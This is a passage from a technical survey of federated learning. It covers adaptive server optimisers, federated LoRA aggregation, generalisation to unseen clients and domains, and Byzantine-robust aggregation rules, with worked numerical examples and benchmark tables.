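where $m_t$ is a running average of the pseudo-gradients, $v_t$ tracks their squares and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Clients do nothing new and remember nothing, so the method suits phones. According to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021), FedAdam and its relative FedYogi converge much faster than FedAvg on several federated benchmarks and reach higher accuracy. Running Adam on the clients is harder, because skewed data make their running averages diverge, and synchronising these doubles the communication.

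*Client-Centric Federated Adaptive Optimization* describes server-side methods as mitigating client drift, but in the two-client example they do so only indirectly. At 0.61, the clients' changes cancel and the pseudo-gradient is zero, so Adam would settle at the same point as FedAvg. The methods help because smaller client steps reduce drift, and a larger server step can make up for them.

*Training Heterogeneous Client Models using Knowledge Distillation in Serverless Federated Learning* (2024) describes how FedDF combines parameter averaging with distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the outputs of others. The server averages the client models, runs each client model on a set of unlabelled examples, and then trains the averaged model to reproduce their outputs. Clients can use different network architectures, in which case the server builds one model for each architecture.

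FedDF requires the server to have suitable data, which can be unlabelled, and to be able to run each client's model individually. *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* (2020) introduced the method and reported reasonably good results with a set about half the size of the local training data. Performance fell abruptly when the examples came from a very different source, so FedDF is easier to use for everyday photographs than for medical scans.

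### Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters

Much of this work trained small networks from scratch. By 2026 many federations instead fine-tune a large pretrained model, and sending all its parameters in every round would use too much bandwidth. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction $BA^\top$, where $B$ and $A$ each have $r$ columns. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and $r=64$, the client sends an eighth as many numbers as it would for the full matrix.

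The obvious way to federate LoRA, averaging the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately as FedAvg would, can introduce an error because the model uses their product, and the product of two averages generally differs from the average of the products. For example, suppose $B$ and $A$ are single numbers, and one client learns $B=1$ and $A=1$ while the other learns $B=-1$ and $A=-1$. Both have learned the same correction, $BA=1$, but the separate averages are zero, so the combined correction is also zero.

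With $n$ equally weighted clients, the error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i B_iA_i^\top-\bar B\bar A^\top=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(B_i-\bar B)(A_i-\bar A)^\top,$$

where the bars denote averages. It is large when clients change both factors in different ways, which skewed data encourage. It is zero if either factor is the same at every client. LoRA-A2, one of the methods that Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe in *LEAN*, takes advantage of this by freezing $A$ and $B$ in turn and averaging only the one in training.

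Hu and colleagues stress that the problem can arise even with identical data. Swapping two columns of $B$ and the matching columns of $A$ leaves the product unchanged, so two clients can learn the same correction with the columns in a different order. The server cannot easily match the columns across clients. Starting every client from the same adapter probably keeps the columns aligned for a while, as a common starting point does for FedAvg, but long local training can undo this.

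FLoRA multiplies each client's factors first and then averages the products, which removes the error, but the average no longer has low rank. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 and adapters of rank 64, sending out the factors of eight clients takes as many numbers as sending the full correction. With more clients, the factors take more numbers than the full correction, so LoRA no longer makes downloads smaller.

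Exact averaging doesn't stop drift either. Hu and colleagues simulated three islands with 100 birds each. Each island had a different dominant species, which made up 88 of its birds. The three species were easy to tell apart by height, weight and wingspan, and the model was only a three by three matrix. The accuracy of FLoRA with rank-2 adapters was still erratic, sometimes exceeding 80% and once falling below 60%. Each island's model had learned to favour that island's dominant species, and the average changed from round to round.

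LEAN, their alternative, does not average during training. The server keeps a library of pairs, each with one column of $B$ and one of $A$. Each client takes a random selection of pairs, trains them on its own data and returns them for other clients to train further. Local training also penalises distance from the starting values, as FedProx does. On image and text tasks, LEAN beat methods based on averaging in most settings and sent substantially less data. Under heavy skew, the averaging methods failed to learn anything useful, while LEAN still worked. Hu and colleagues expect that its advantage may vanish when classes are spread evenly across clients.

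## Out-of-client shift and unseen data

Corrections for client drift bring the shared model closer to the optimum of the participants' joint loss, but that optimum may be a poor one for clients outside the federation. A hospital may buy a model it did not help train, and many phones may run one without ever taking part in training. The participants are only a sample of the clients that use the model, and a model can fit that sample closely but perform poorly on other clients' data.

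### Participants as a sample

Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, turn this view into an objective. They treat each client $c$ as a draw from a population $\mathcal{P}$ of clients, and each example as a draw from that client's own distribution $D_c$. With equal weights, the loss that matters is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_c}\big[\ell(w;x,y)\big],$$

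where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Training only has access to the examples of the clients that took part, so two gaps open up:

- The out-of-sample gap is the participants' expected loss on new data minus their loss on the training data.
- The participation gap is the expected loss on clients drawn from the whole population minus the participants' expected loss on new data.

A participating hospital meets the out-of-sample gap when it scans next month's patients. A hospital that never took part meets both.

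The participation gap can be calculated exactly in a one-parameter example. Suppose that each client $c$ has a best parameter value $\theta_c$, that these values have variance $v$ across the population, and that a shared value $w$ gives client $c$ a loss of $(w-\theta_c)^2$. With $M$ participants, the best shared $w$ is the mean of their values. The expected loss is then $v(1-1/M)$ for participants and $v(1+1/M)$ for newcomers, so the participation gap is $2v/M$. The gap is zero if all clients are alike, and it shrinks as more clients join, but more data from the same clients would not reduce it.

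Newcomers may also come from a different population, such as hospitals with a make of scanner that no participant owns. If their values have the same spread but their centre is a distance $\delta$ from the old one, their expected loss rises by a further $\delta^2$. Recruiting more participants from the old population does not reduce this term.

### The size of the participation gap

Yuan and colleagues measured both gaps by holding out some clients entirely, for example 20%, and part of the data of every remaining client. Earlier experiments had usually done only one of these, which cannot separate the gaps. The table gives accuracy after federated training on four image tasks and two text tasks. The text tasks are predicting the next character in Shakespeare and the next word in posts on Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum.

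| Task | Training data | New data, same clients | New clients | Participation gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMNIST, digits | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.9% | 0.7 |
| EMNIST, digits and letters | 91.8% | 86.3% | 85.4% | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 83.3% | 81.6% | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% | 3.0 |
| Shakespeare | 58.8% | 56.5% | 56.2% | 0.3 |
| Stack Overflow | 26.4% | 25.5% | 25.2% | 0.3 |

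The participation gap is small compared with the out-of-sample gap on every task except EMNIST digits. Training on the pooled data still left participation gaps of 0.4 to 4.3 points, so model averaging is not the cause. Yuan and colleagues also found a longer tail of low accuracies among new clients than among participants, which the average accuracies hide.

The participation gap hardly shows up under Dirichlet splits, which much of the research into client drift relies on. On EMNIST digits, a label-based split gave clients more uneven class proportions than the natural division by writer did, yet the participation gap was much smaller. A simulated client that holds only sevens still has sevens from many writers, so a few such clients cover the population's handwriting well, whereas a client in the natural division has only one person's handwriting.

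Yuan and colleagues therefore propose a semantic partition for datasets without natural clients. A pretrained network turns each image into a feature vector, and clustering groups similar images within each class. The procedure then matches groups across classes, so one client might receive thin slanted sevens and thin slanted fours. The CIFAR results in the table come from such partitions. The gap was minimal when the same images were partitioned by label.

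The number of clients mattered more than the amount of data from each. One test on EMNIST digits kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied the number of clients, from 5% of them with 128 examples each to 80% with 8 each. Training on more clients gave better accuracy, both on new clients and on new data from the clients that took part.

The theoretical paper *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) uses the same two gaps in its error bounds. The underlying assumption is that future clients come from the same population as the participants. Yuan and colleagues defend this assumption for cross-device federations, which have many clients, but it is much harder to defend for a federation of four hospitals.

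### Accuracy on a domain outside the federation

Accuracy can fall much further when the new client belongs to a different domain. In Huang and colleagues' 2023 benchmark, FedAvg averaged 78.3% on PACS when all four domains took part, but 52.6% on held-out domains. The average fell from 58.1% to 26.8% on Digits, which combines four digit datasets, and from 75.6% to 62.2% on Office-Caltech, which has object images from four sources.

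These drops of 13 to 31 points were measured on different networks and datasets from the gaps of 0.3 to 3.0 points in the table above, so the two sets of figures are not exactly comparable. They are still consistent with the one-parameter example, in which a new population adds a term that more participants cannot remove. Research on this problem falls into two groups, depending on whether the new domain can supply any data before training ends.

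### Adaptation with unlabelled target data

In federated domain adaptation, the new client, called the target, has inputs but no labels, such as a hospital with thousands of scans that nobody has annotated. The target joins the training, and the labelled clients serve as sources.

FADA aligns the features of source and target by adversarial training. A feature extractor $G$ turns each image into a vector, and a second network, the discriminator $D$, estimates the probability that a vector came from the source. In the usual form of the method, the discriminator is trained to increase

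$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{source}}\big[\log D(G(x))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{target}}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(x))\big)\big],$$

while the extractor is trained to reduce it. If training succeeds, the discriminator cannot tell the two apart, and a classifier trained on the source's labels has a chance of working on the target. The discriminator needs vectors from both sides, however, so features leave the clients even though images do not.

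Alignment can also fail when the classes occur in different proportions. For example, the source could be the earlier cancer centre, where half of the scans show a tumour, and the target the general hospital, where one in twenty does. If the features match perfectly overall, a classifier reports tumours equally often at both places, so one that is accurate at the cancer centre would report a tumour in half of the general hospital's scans. At least 45% of all scans there would then be false alarms. Huang and colleagues assume constant class proportions in their definition of out-of-client shift, which rules out this failure.

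KD3A uses distillation instead of alignment. For example, five source models might classify one unlabelled scan. Three predict a tumour with probabilities 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97, one predicts no tumour with probability 0.92, and one has low confidence in either class. KD3A first discards the low-confidence prediction, using a threshold that the 2023 benchmark sets between 0.90 and 0.95. It then takes the majority class and averages the predictions for that class, which gives a provisional label of 0.95 for a tumour. Labels backed by more models get more weight when the target's model trains on them. KD3A also gives more weight to sources whose predictions strengthen the consensus. The consensus can still be wrong, since models from five hospitals with the same scanner may all misclassify an image from a different scanner.

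COPA uses one shared feature extractor and a separate classifier, or head, for each domain. The server averages the extractors but not the heads, and sends all the heads to every client. Each client then trains its extractor to produce features that the other domains' heads can also classify, which discourages features that work at only one hospital. COPA classifies data from a new domain by taking a vote across the heads. If unlabelled target data are available, the heads' combined predictions can serve as provisional labels. COPA requires a particular kind of normalisation layer, so a federation may have to modify an existing model to use it.

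How much a target should rely on other clients depends on how different they are and how much data it has. Suppose the target estimates its gradient from $n$ examples, with an expected squared error of $s^2/n$, while the source's gradient is exact but lies at distance $d$ from the target's true one. A mixture with weight $\beta$ on the source has the expected squared error

$$\beta^2 d^2+(1-\beta)^2\,\frac{s^2}{n},\qquad\text{smallest at}\quad \beta=\frac{s^2/n}{d^2+s^2/n}.$$

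With $s^2=100$ and $d^2=1$, the best weight on the source is 0.8 for 25 target examples, 0.5 for 100 and 0.1 for 900. *Principled Federated Domain Adaptation* (2023) derives a decomposition of this kind for a wide range of aggregation rules and uses it to set the weights automatically. For this, the target must compute its own gradient, which usually requires at least a few labels.

All these methods assume that the developers know the target in advance and can include it in training. A company that sells a diagnostic model to hundreds of hospitals would have to run the adaptation again for each customer.

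### Generalisation without target data

Federated domain generalisation aims to train a model that works on a domain absent from every client's training data. Outside federated learning, the usual approach is to compare several domains and keep the features that work in all of them. Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization* that privacy and communication limits typically rule out comparing data across domains directly. A client that holds only one domain cannot make the comparison locally either.

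FedDG, a method for medical images, has clients exchange part of their data. A Fourier transform splits an image $x$ into an amplitude spectrum $A(x)$ and a phase spectrum $P(x)$. The amplitude mostly carries brightness, contrast and texture, which vary between scanners, while the phase carries the position of edges and shapes. A client can therefore give its own image the look of another client's image $x'$ by mixing the amplitudes:

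$$\tilde{x}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\Big[\big((1-\lambda)A(x)+\lambda A(x')\big)\,e^{iP(x)}\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse transform and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The anatomy, and therefore the diagnosis, stays the same, so the client can train on $\tilde{x}$ with the original label.

The exchange requires clients to upload the amplitude spectra of all their images, which Bai and colleagues regard as a violation of the privacy protocol. An amplitude spectrum is not enough to determine the image, but it still contains information about an individual patient's scan.

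CCST shares less detailed information. It describes a style by the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel of a network's features, and clients pass these statistics to one another. A client with features $f$ then re-renders its images in another client's style through

$$\sigma_{\text{other}}\,\frac{f-\mu_{\text{own}}}{\sigma_{\text{own}}}+\mu_{\text{other}}.$$

*Federated Domain Generalization with Latent Space Inversion* (2025) still objects that both methods share data statistics directly between clients. The range of styles they produce is also limited. *Multi-Source Collaborative Style Augmentation and Domain-Invariant Learning for Federated Domain Generalization* (2025) classes both as interpolation and attributes part of its method's advantage to exploring a broader range of styles. If every participating hospital has the same scanner, interpolating between their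 styles produces almost no new ones.

FedSR shares no statistics at all. Each client adds two penalties to its local loss:

$$F_i(w)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2+\gamma\, I(x;z\mid y),$$

where $z$ is the representation of input $x$. The first penalty keeps representations small. The second is the information that $z$ still carries about the input once the label $y$ is known, for example which scanner took a picture that shows a tumour. Removing it should leave features that depend on the disease only. A client with a single scanner has no direct way to learn which of its features are peculiar to that scanner, however, so the penalty has to work by compression alone.

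FedGA changes the weights the server uses to average the clients' models. For each client, it computes how much worse the averaged model $w$ performs on the client's data than the model $w_i$ the client has just trained, $F_i(w)-F_i(w_i)$. It then gives clients with larger gaps more weight in the next average, aiming to make the gaps equal. In the five-hospital example, averaging displaces the fifth hospital's model the most, so FedGA would probably raise that hospital's weight. *FedSemiDG* (2025) applies the same principle to medical image segmentation with few labels. It starts with equal weights and uses a substitute for the gap that does not need a label for every image. Equal gaps among participants do not guarantee a small gap on data from elsewhere, which has to be tested by experiment.

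### Results in the 2023 benchmark

The table gives average accuracy over the held-out domains, with rounded figures from Huang and colleagues. Office-31 contains 31 classes of office objects from three sources.

| Method | Data from the held-out domain | Digits | PACS | Office-Caltech | Office-31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | None | 26.8% | 52.6% | 62.2% | 14.9% |
| SCAFFOLD | None | 43.1% | 38.1% | 47.2% | 9.6% |
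| COPA | None | 27.4% | 52.4% | 60.5% | 15.4% |
| FedGA | None | 42.4% | 47.7% | 55.4% | 12.7% |
| COPA | Unlabelled | 44.1% | 61.3% | 64.3% | 27.0% |
| KD3A | Unlabelled | 57.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% | 29.8% |

COPA shows the effect of target data most clearly because it was tested both with and without such data. Access to unlabelled target images raised its accuracy by 17 points on Digits, 9 on PACS, 4 on Office-Caltech and 12 on Office-31. Without target data, COPA was about as accurate as FedAvg.

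FedGA scored almost 16 points higher than FedAvg on Digits but lower on the other three datasets. SCAFFOLD, which corrects client drift but does not account for unseen domains, had a slightly larger gain over FedAvg on Digits and larger drops on the other three. FedGA's result on Digits is therefore poor evidence that its weighting helps the model learn features that carry over to new domains.

Target data did not help on every domain. When SVHN, a collection of house-number images, was the held-out domain in Digits, every method scored between 8% and 18%, and guessing would give about 10%. KD3A scored 14.3%. Its high average comes mostly from MNIST and USPS, the two collections of handwritten numerals, where it scored 83.9% and 97.5%, compared with 32.6% and 47.2% for FedAvg. The SVHN images are colour photographs with cluttered backgrounds, and the source models were probably wrong too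 often for their agreement to be useful.

### Fourteen methods with a hundred clients

Bai and colleagues ran a broader test, with 14 methods, seven datasets and 100 clients. A parameter $\lambda$ controls how the domains are spread across clients. At $\lambda=1$, every client has the same mixture of domains. At $\lambda=0$, each client has data from only one domain if there are more clients than domains; otherwise, each client has one or more whole domains to itself. The researchers used a separate validation domain, rather than the test domain, to decide when to stop training.

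The next table shows results at $\lambda=0$ for FedAvg (with Adam on the server) and four methods designed for unseen domains. FedADG uses a generative adversarial network, and each client trains four models at once. FedGMA prioritises the parts of the update whose direction most clients share. IWildCam consists of photographs from wildlife cameras. Its figures are F1 scores averaged over species, so rare animals have the same weight as common ones. Py150 is a code-completion task in which each repository is a domain.

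| Dataset | FedAvg | FedDG | FedADG | FedSR | FedGMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| IWildCam | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Py150 | 0.64 | – | – | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

FedAvg came first on four of the five datasets. The exception, CelebA, tests a different problem, since the model must predict hair colour for men and women and both groups are present in training. On CelebA, SCAFFOLD reached 0.80 and AFL, a method for evening out accuracy between groups, reached 0.83.

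The number of clients is part of the explanation. On PACS, FedADG and FedSR failed once there were more than about 20 clients, while the performance of FedAvg and FedDG changed little. Methods from outside federated learning also performed worse when each client applied them to its own data. Fish, which aligns the gradients of different domains, scored 0.94 on pooled PACS data and 0.35 with 100 clients at $\lambda=0.1$.

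More frequent averaging did not reliably help on unseen domains. With total computation fixed, Bai and colleagues obtained the best PACS results with only about 10 rounds and long local training between them. Client-drift theory would predict the opposite for accuracy on the participants' own data. The researchers suggest that infrequent averaging may act as regularisation, but leave the question open.

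### Pretrained models and newer comparisons

The two benchmarks report very different results on PACS. FedAvg scored 95% on an unseen domain in the experiments of Bai and colleagues, who trained on cartoons and sketches only, but between 46% and 61% in the 2023 benchmark. *Multi-Source Collaborative Style Augmentation* lists COPA at 85.1% on PACS, against 52.4% in the 2023 benchmark. The images are the same, so they cannot explain either difference. The most likely cause is the networks' starting weights, since a network already trained on millions of varied images has far less to learn from the federation. In the 2023 benchmark, FedAvg reached only 76% on photographs even when the photograph client took part, which suggests that the networks were weak in general.

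Bai and colleagues also measured how much room there is to improve accuracy on an unseen domain. They divided accuracy on the test domain after training without it by accuracy after training with some of its data. The ratio was 0.96 for PACS and 0.45 for IWildCam. Under those conditions, a better method can gain little on PACS but much more on IWildCam, where the test images come from wildlife cameras in new places.

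*FedUDG* (2026) tests federations where some clients have no labels, on six image domains that appear to be those of the DomainNet collection. FedGA averaged 76.6%, FedAlign 77.8% and FedDIM 78.3%, but these differences are small compared with the effects of data split and domain. When the split across clients became much more uneven ($\alpha$ fell from 10 to 0.1), all three methods lost eight to ten points. Scores varied even more between domains. At $\alpha=10$, the three methods scored 93% to 94% on real images but only 44% to 51% on infographics.

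Other recent work starts from vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with captions and classify an image by comparing it with a short text for each class. Clients can leave the large network unchanged and train only a soft prompt, a few vectors that replace words in that text, so they send very little. *Federated Domain Generalization with Domain-specific Soft Prompts Generation* (2025) trains a generator that produces prompts for different domains. It tests this approach by holding out one domain at a time on Office-Home and DomainNet, and compares it with PromptFL, FedCLIP and other prompt-based methods.

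Pretraining makes results on a held-out domain harder to interpret. Pretraining data drawn from much of the public web almost certainly includes captioned sketches, clip art and paintings. If one of these is the held-out domain, it is new to the federation but not to the model, so a high score may owe little to the federated method. Scans from a hospital's private archive are less likely to have been in the pretraining data, so they would make a stricter test.

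### An unseen hospital

Camelyon17 comes closest to the case of a hospital outside the federation. It contains about 410,000 images from tissue slides, used to detect breast cancer. Bai and colleagues divided the images from three hospitals among 100 simulated clients for training, chose the model on a fourth hospital's images and tested it on a fifth's.

FedAvg reached 95% accuracy at the fifth hospital regardless of how the data were distributed, compared with 90% for training on the pooled images. FedDG, although designed for medical images, scored only 86% to 87%, so exchanging amplitude spectra reduced both privacy and accuracy here. Training without the fifth hospital's data gave 97% of the accuracy of training with them, so adding them would have changed little.

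The result is encouraging for plain averaging (FedAvg), but it covers one test hospital and one task. The simulation also leaves out many differences between hospitals in a real federation, such as their record systems, patient groups and labelling habits. FedAvg did far worse on IWildCam, where new sites differ more. With the 243 training cameras divided among 100 clients and no camera shared between them, it scored 0.20, against 0.34 for a model trained on the pooled data.

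## Byzantine attacks and robust aggregation

The methods for client drift and unseen data assume that every client trains as instructed and reports the result truthfully. The server cannot check this because it sees only the updates clients send. In the earlier example, five hospitals sent updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0. If a sixth client joins and sends −50, the mean falls from 1.4 to about −7.2, so a single client has reversed the direction of training.

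Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no linear combination of the updates, whatever the weights, tolerates even one Byzantine client. Such a client can send an update large enough to dominate the result, however small its fixed weight.

It is therefore reasonable to treat an outlying update as possibly hostile. A server that wrongly ignores the honest hospital at 3.0 gets 1.0 instead of 1.4, whereas wrongly trusting the sixth client can do unlimited damage. That client need not be malicious. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, list software and hardware bugs as causes of such behaviour, alongside poisoned data and deliberate attack.

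### The threat model

In this literature $n$ is the number of clients, not of examples, and $f$ is the number of Byzantine clients among them. The server is honest but does not know which clients are Byzantine. In the worst case, the attackers know what the honest clients send and coordinate their own updates. The loss of a client that lies about its data is meaningless, so the federation now tries to minimise the average loss over the set $H$ of honest clients only:

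$$F_H(w)=\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}F_i(w).$$

The theory assumes that $f<n/2$. If half the clients or more were Byzantine, they could pass themselves off as the honest group.

Unlike a backdoor, an untargeted attack aims to lower the model's general accuracy. Most aggregation rules are a response to untargeted attacks, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, and Huang and colleagues sort into much the same families:

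- **Flipped labels.** The client trains normally on data with false labels. In symmetric flipping a false label can be any other class, and in pair flipping it is always one similar class.
- **Random values.** The client sends noise in place of an update.
- **Reversed updates.** The client sends an update that points away from the direction of improvement.
- **Small coordinated shifts.** Several clients send the same slightly wrong update, which stays within the spread of the honest ones. One such attack, Min-Sum, limits the total squared distance between the false update and the honest ones.
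- **Copies.** The attackers all repeat one honest client's update, which gives that client too much influence.

The −50 in the example is easy to spot because no honest hospital sends anything like it. Smaller shifts are harder to detect, especially when honest updates vary widely. If all five hospitals sent values between 0.9 and 1.1, an attacker staying inside that range could hardly move the mean. When honest updates range from 0.9 to 3.0, an attacker can move it much further without leaving the range.

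Pair flipping is also hard to recognise, because a client that consistently labels one class as another sends much the same update as an honest client that follows a different labelling rule (concept shift).

### Medians and trimmed means

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values separately for each model parameter. For the six numbers in the example, it is 1.0. The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately, but drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. If it drops one value at each end, it removes −50 and 3.0 and also returns 1.0.

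Aggregating each parameter separately can fail when clients update different parts of the model. Suppose that three clients send $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The mean is a third in each coordinate, but the median is zero in each, so taking the median leaves the model unchanged even though every client sent a nonzero update. Something similar can happen under heavy label skew, where each client has its own classes.

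RFA, short for robust federated aggregation, uses the geometric median instead. This is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\arg\min_v \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert v-g_i\rVert .$$

Here $g_i$ is the update from client $i$. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the updates, so an update's pull on it grows with distance. The geometric median minimises the sum of unsquared distances, so an update at −50 pulls no harder than one at 0.9. For the three clients above, the geometric median and the mean are both a third in each coordinate.

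RFA approximates this point by repeatedly averaging the updates, weighting each one by the inverse of its distance from the current estimate. In the six-client example, the estimate starts at the mean of −7.2, moves to −0.63, 0.82 and 0.96, and approaches 1.0. RFA does not need the number of Byzantine clients as an input.

### Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one client's update and discards all the others. It gives each client $i$ a score,

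$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to $g_i$, and selects the update with the lowest score. With six clients and one attacker, each score covers three neighbours. The two updates of 1.0 score 0.02, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.06, the one of 3.0 scores 11.61 and the one of −50 scores about 7,793. Krum therefore returns 1.0.

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all stop the attacker, but they also discard what was unusual about the fifth hospital. Each returns the value it would have returned if that hospital had sent 1.2.

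Krum is also wasteful when most clients are honest, because it uses only one of their updates. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m=5$, it drops only the update of −50 and returns 1.4, the mean of the honest updates.

Bulyan guards against updates that are close to the others in overall distance but far off in a few of a large model's millions of parameters. It first uses Krum's scores to select a set of updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages only the selected values nearest their median. Tolerating $f$ attackers requires $n\ge 4f+3$ clients, so even one attacker requires at least seven.

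All three rules compare every pair of clients, so their computation grows with the square of the number of clients. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a rule with strong error bounds and almost linear running time. In its experiments, the rule nullified many existing attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack.

### Spectral filtering, clipping and trust scores

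DnC (divide and conquer) looks for the direction in which the updates vary most, assuming that attackers who push in the same direction create much of that variation. It picks a random subset of the parameters to save computation, subtracts the mean, and finds the main direction with a singular value decomposition. It then discards the updates that lie furthest out along that direction and averages the rest. In the example, discarding one update removes −50 and gives an average of 1.4.

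Norm clipping includes every client, but shortens any update longer than a threshold to that threshold before taking the mean. With a threshold of 3, the fifth hospital keeps its full update, the attacker's −50 becomes −3, and the mean is 0.67. This limits the attacker's influence but does not remove it. Centred clipping is a variant that measures each client's distance from the previous round's aggregate instead of from zero.

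FLTrust requires the server to have a small clean dataset of its own. The server trains on it to get a reference update $g_0$ and gives client $i$ the trust score

$$T_i=\max\left(0,\frac{\langle g_i,g_0\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right),$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, or zero if they point in opposing directions. It then rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them with the scores as weights. If the server's own update is 1.0, all five hospitals get full trust and the attacker gets none. The result is 1.0, since the fifth hospital keeps its vote on the direction but loses the extra length. FLTrust does not need an honest majority, but it does need good server data. If those data produced an update of −1, FLTrust would ignore all five hospitals and follow the attacker.

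The table compares the rules for two choices by the sixth client. The honest mean is 1.4 in both cases.

| Rule | Sixth client sends −50 | Sixth client sends −0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | −7.17 | 1.08 |
| Median, geometric median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, one value per end | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum, five updates kept | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| DnC, one update removed | 1.4 | 0.7 |
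| Norm clipping at 3 | 0.67 | 1.08 |
| FLTrust, server update of 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Multi-Krum and DnC do best against the crude attack and worst against the subtle one. At −0.5, the attacker is closer to the main group than the fifth hospital is, so both rules keep the attacker and discard the hospital. This leaves their result further from the honest mean than plain averaging would.

### A common measure of robustness

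An example with six numbers cannot rank the rules in general. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a single criterion for this. An aggregation rule $A$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any updates and any set $S$ of $n-f$ clients,

$$\lVert A(g_1,\dots,g_n)-\bar g_S\rVert^2\le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert g_i-\bar g_S\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar g_S$ is the mean over $S$. If $S$ is the set of honest clients, the squared error of the rule is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of their updates. The inequality has to hold for every set of that size because the server does not know which one is honest.

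The guarantee therefore weakens as honest clients become less similar. Suppose that $\kappa=1$ and the five hospitals send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. Their variance is 0.004, and no attacker can move the result more than about 0.06 from their mean. Replacing one 1.0 with 3.0 raises the variance to 0.644 and the possible error to 0.80.

More training does not remove this error. *Fixing by Mixing* considers clients that send their exact gradients, with gradient dissimilarity of at most $G^2$ among the honest ones. After $T$ rounds, the best model $\hat w$ satisfies

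$$\lVert\nabla F_H(\hat w)\rVert^2\le 4\kappa G^2+\frac{4L\,\bigl(F_H(w_0)-F^*\bigr)}{T},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change, $w_0$ is the initial model and $F^*$ is the lowest possible honest loss. The last term vanishes as training continues, but $4\kappa G^2$ stays. Training stops when the rule's output is zero, and attackers can make it zero at a point where the honest mean is not. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, add that the error remains even if every client has unlimited data, as long as all clients share one model.

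*Fixing by Mixing* gives each aggregation rule a coefficient $\kappa$ that depends on $r=f/(n-2f)$, where $f$ of the $n$ clients are attackers. Leaving out constant factors, $\kappa$ is $r(1+r)$ for the trimmed mean, $1+r$ for Krum and $(1+r)^2$ for both medians. With one attacker among 100 clients, $r$ is about 0.01. The trimmed mean's coefficient is then also about 0.01, because it drops two values per parameter and averages the other 98. The coefficients for Krum and the medians stay near 1, because these rules still use one typical value instead of averaging over the 99 honest clients. Averaging each update with its nearest neighbours before aggregation removes this disadvantage.

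Practitioners tend to prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, although theoretical support for it came late. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proved a related property for a slightly altered version. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) bounded $\kappa$ for Multi-Krum itself. With 100 clients, ten of them Byzantine, their formulas place the smallest valid $\kappa$ between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum when it keeps 90 updates. These ranges overlap, so they support the preference but don't prove it.

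### Client momentum

Honest updates differ for two reasons. Clients hold different data, and each client computes its gradient on a small random batch, which adds noise. Attackers can hide in either kind of spread, but the server can reduce the noise by asking clients to average their gradients over time. In round $t$, client $i$ sends the momentum

$$m_i^{(t)}=\beta\, m_i^{(t-1)}+(1-\beta)\,g_i^{(t)}$$

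in place of its latest gradient $g_i^{(t)}$, where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. If the noise is independent from round to round, its variance falls by a factor of $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$, which is 19 for $\beta=0.9$. The server then applies its robust rule to the momenta.

Momentum also helps against attacks that build up slowly. A small shift may be undetectable in any one round, but it can ruin training if attackers repeat it in the same direction for hundreds of rounds. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason centred clipping uses both client momentum and the previous round's aggregate. Momentum averages out the noise in honest clients' updates, which makes an attacker's constant push easier to detect.

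Momentum does not remove the spread caused by differences between clients' data. If the fifth hospital's gradients fluctuate around 3.0, its momentum settles near 3.0 and still looks like an outlier. *Robust Distributed Learning* describes such noise reduction as a remedy when clients have similar data, but not very helpful when they do not. Like SCAFFOLD, momentum requires clients to take part repeatedly.

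### The 2023 attack benchmark

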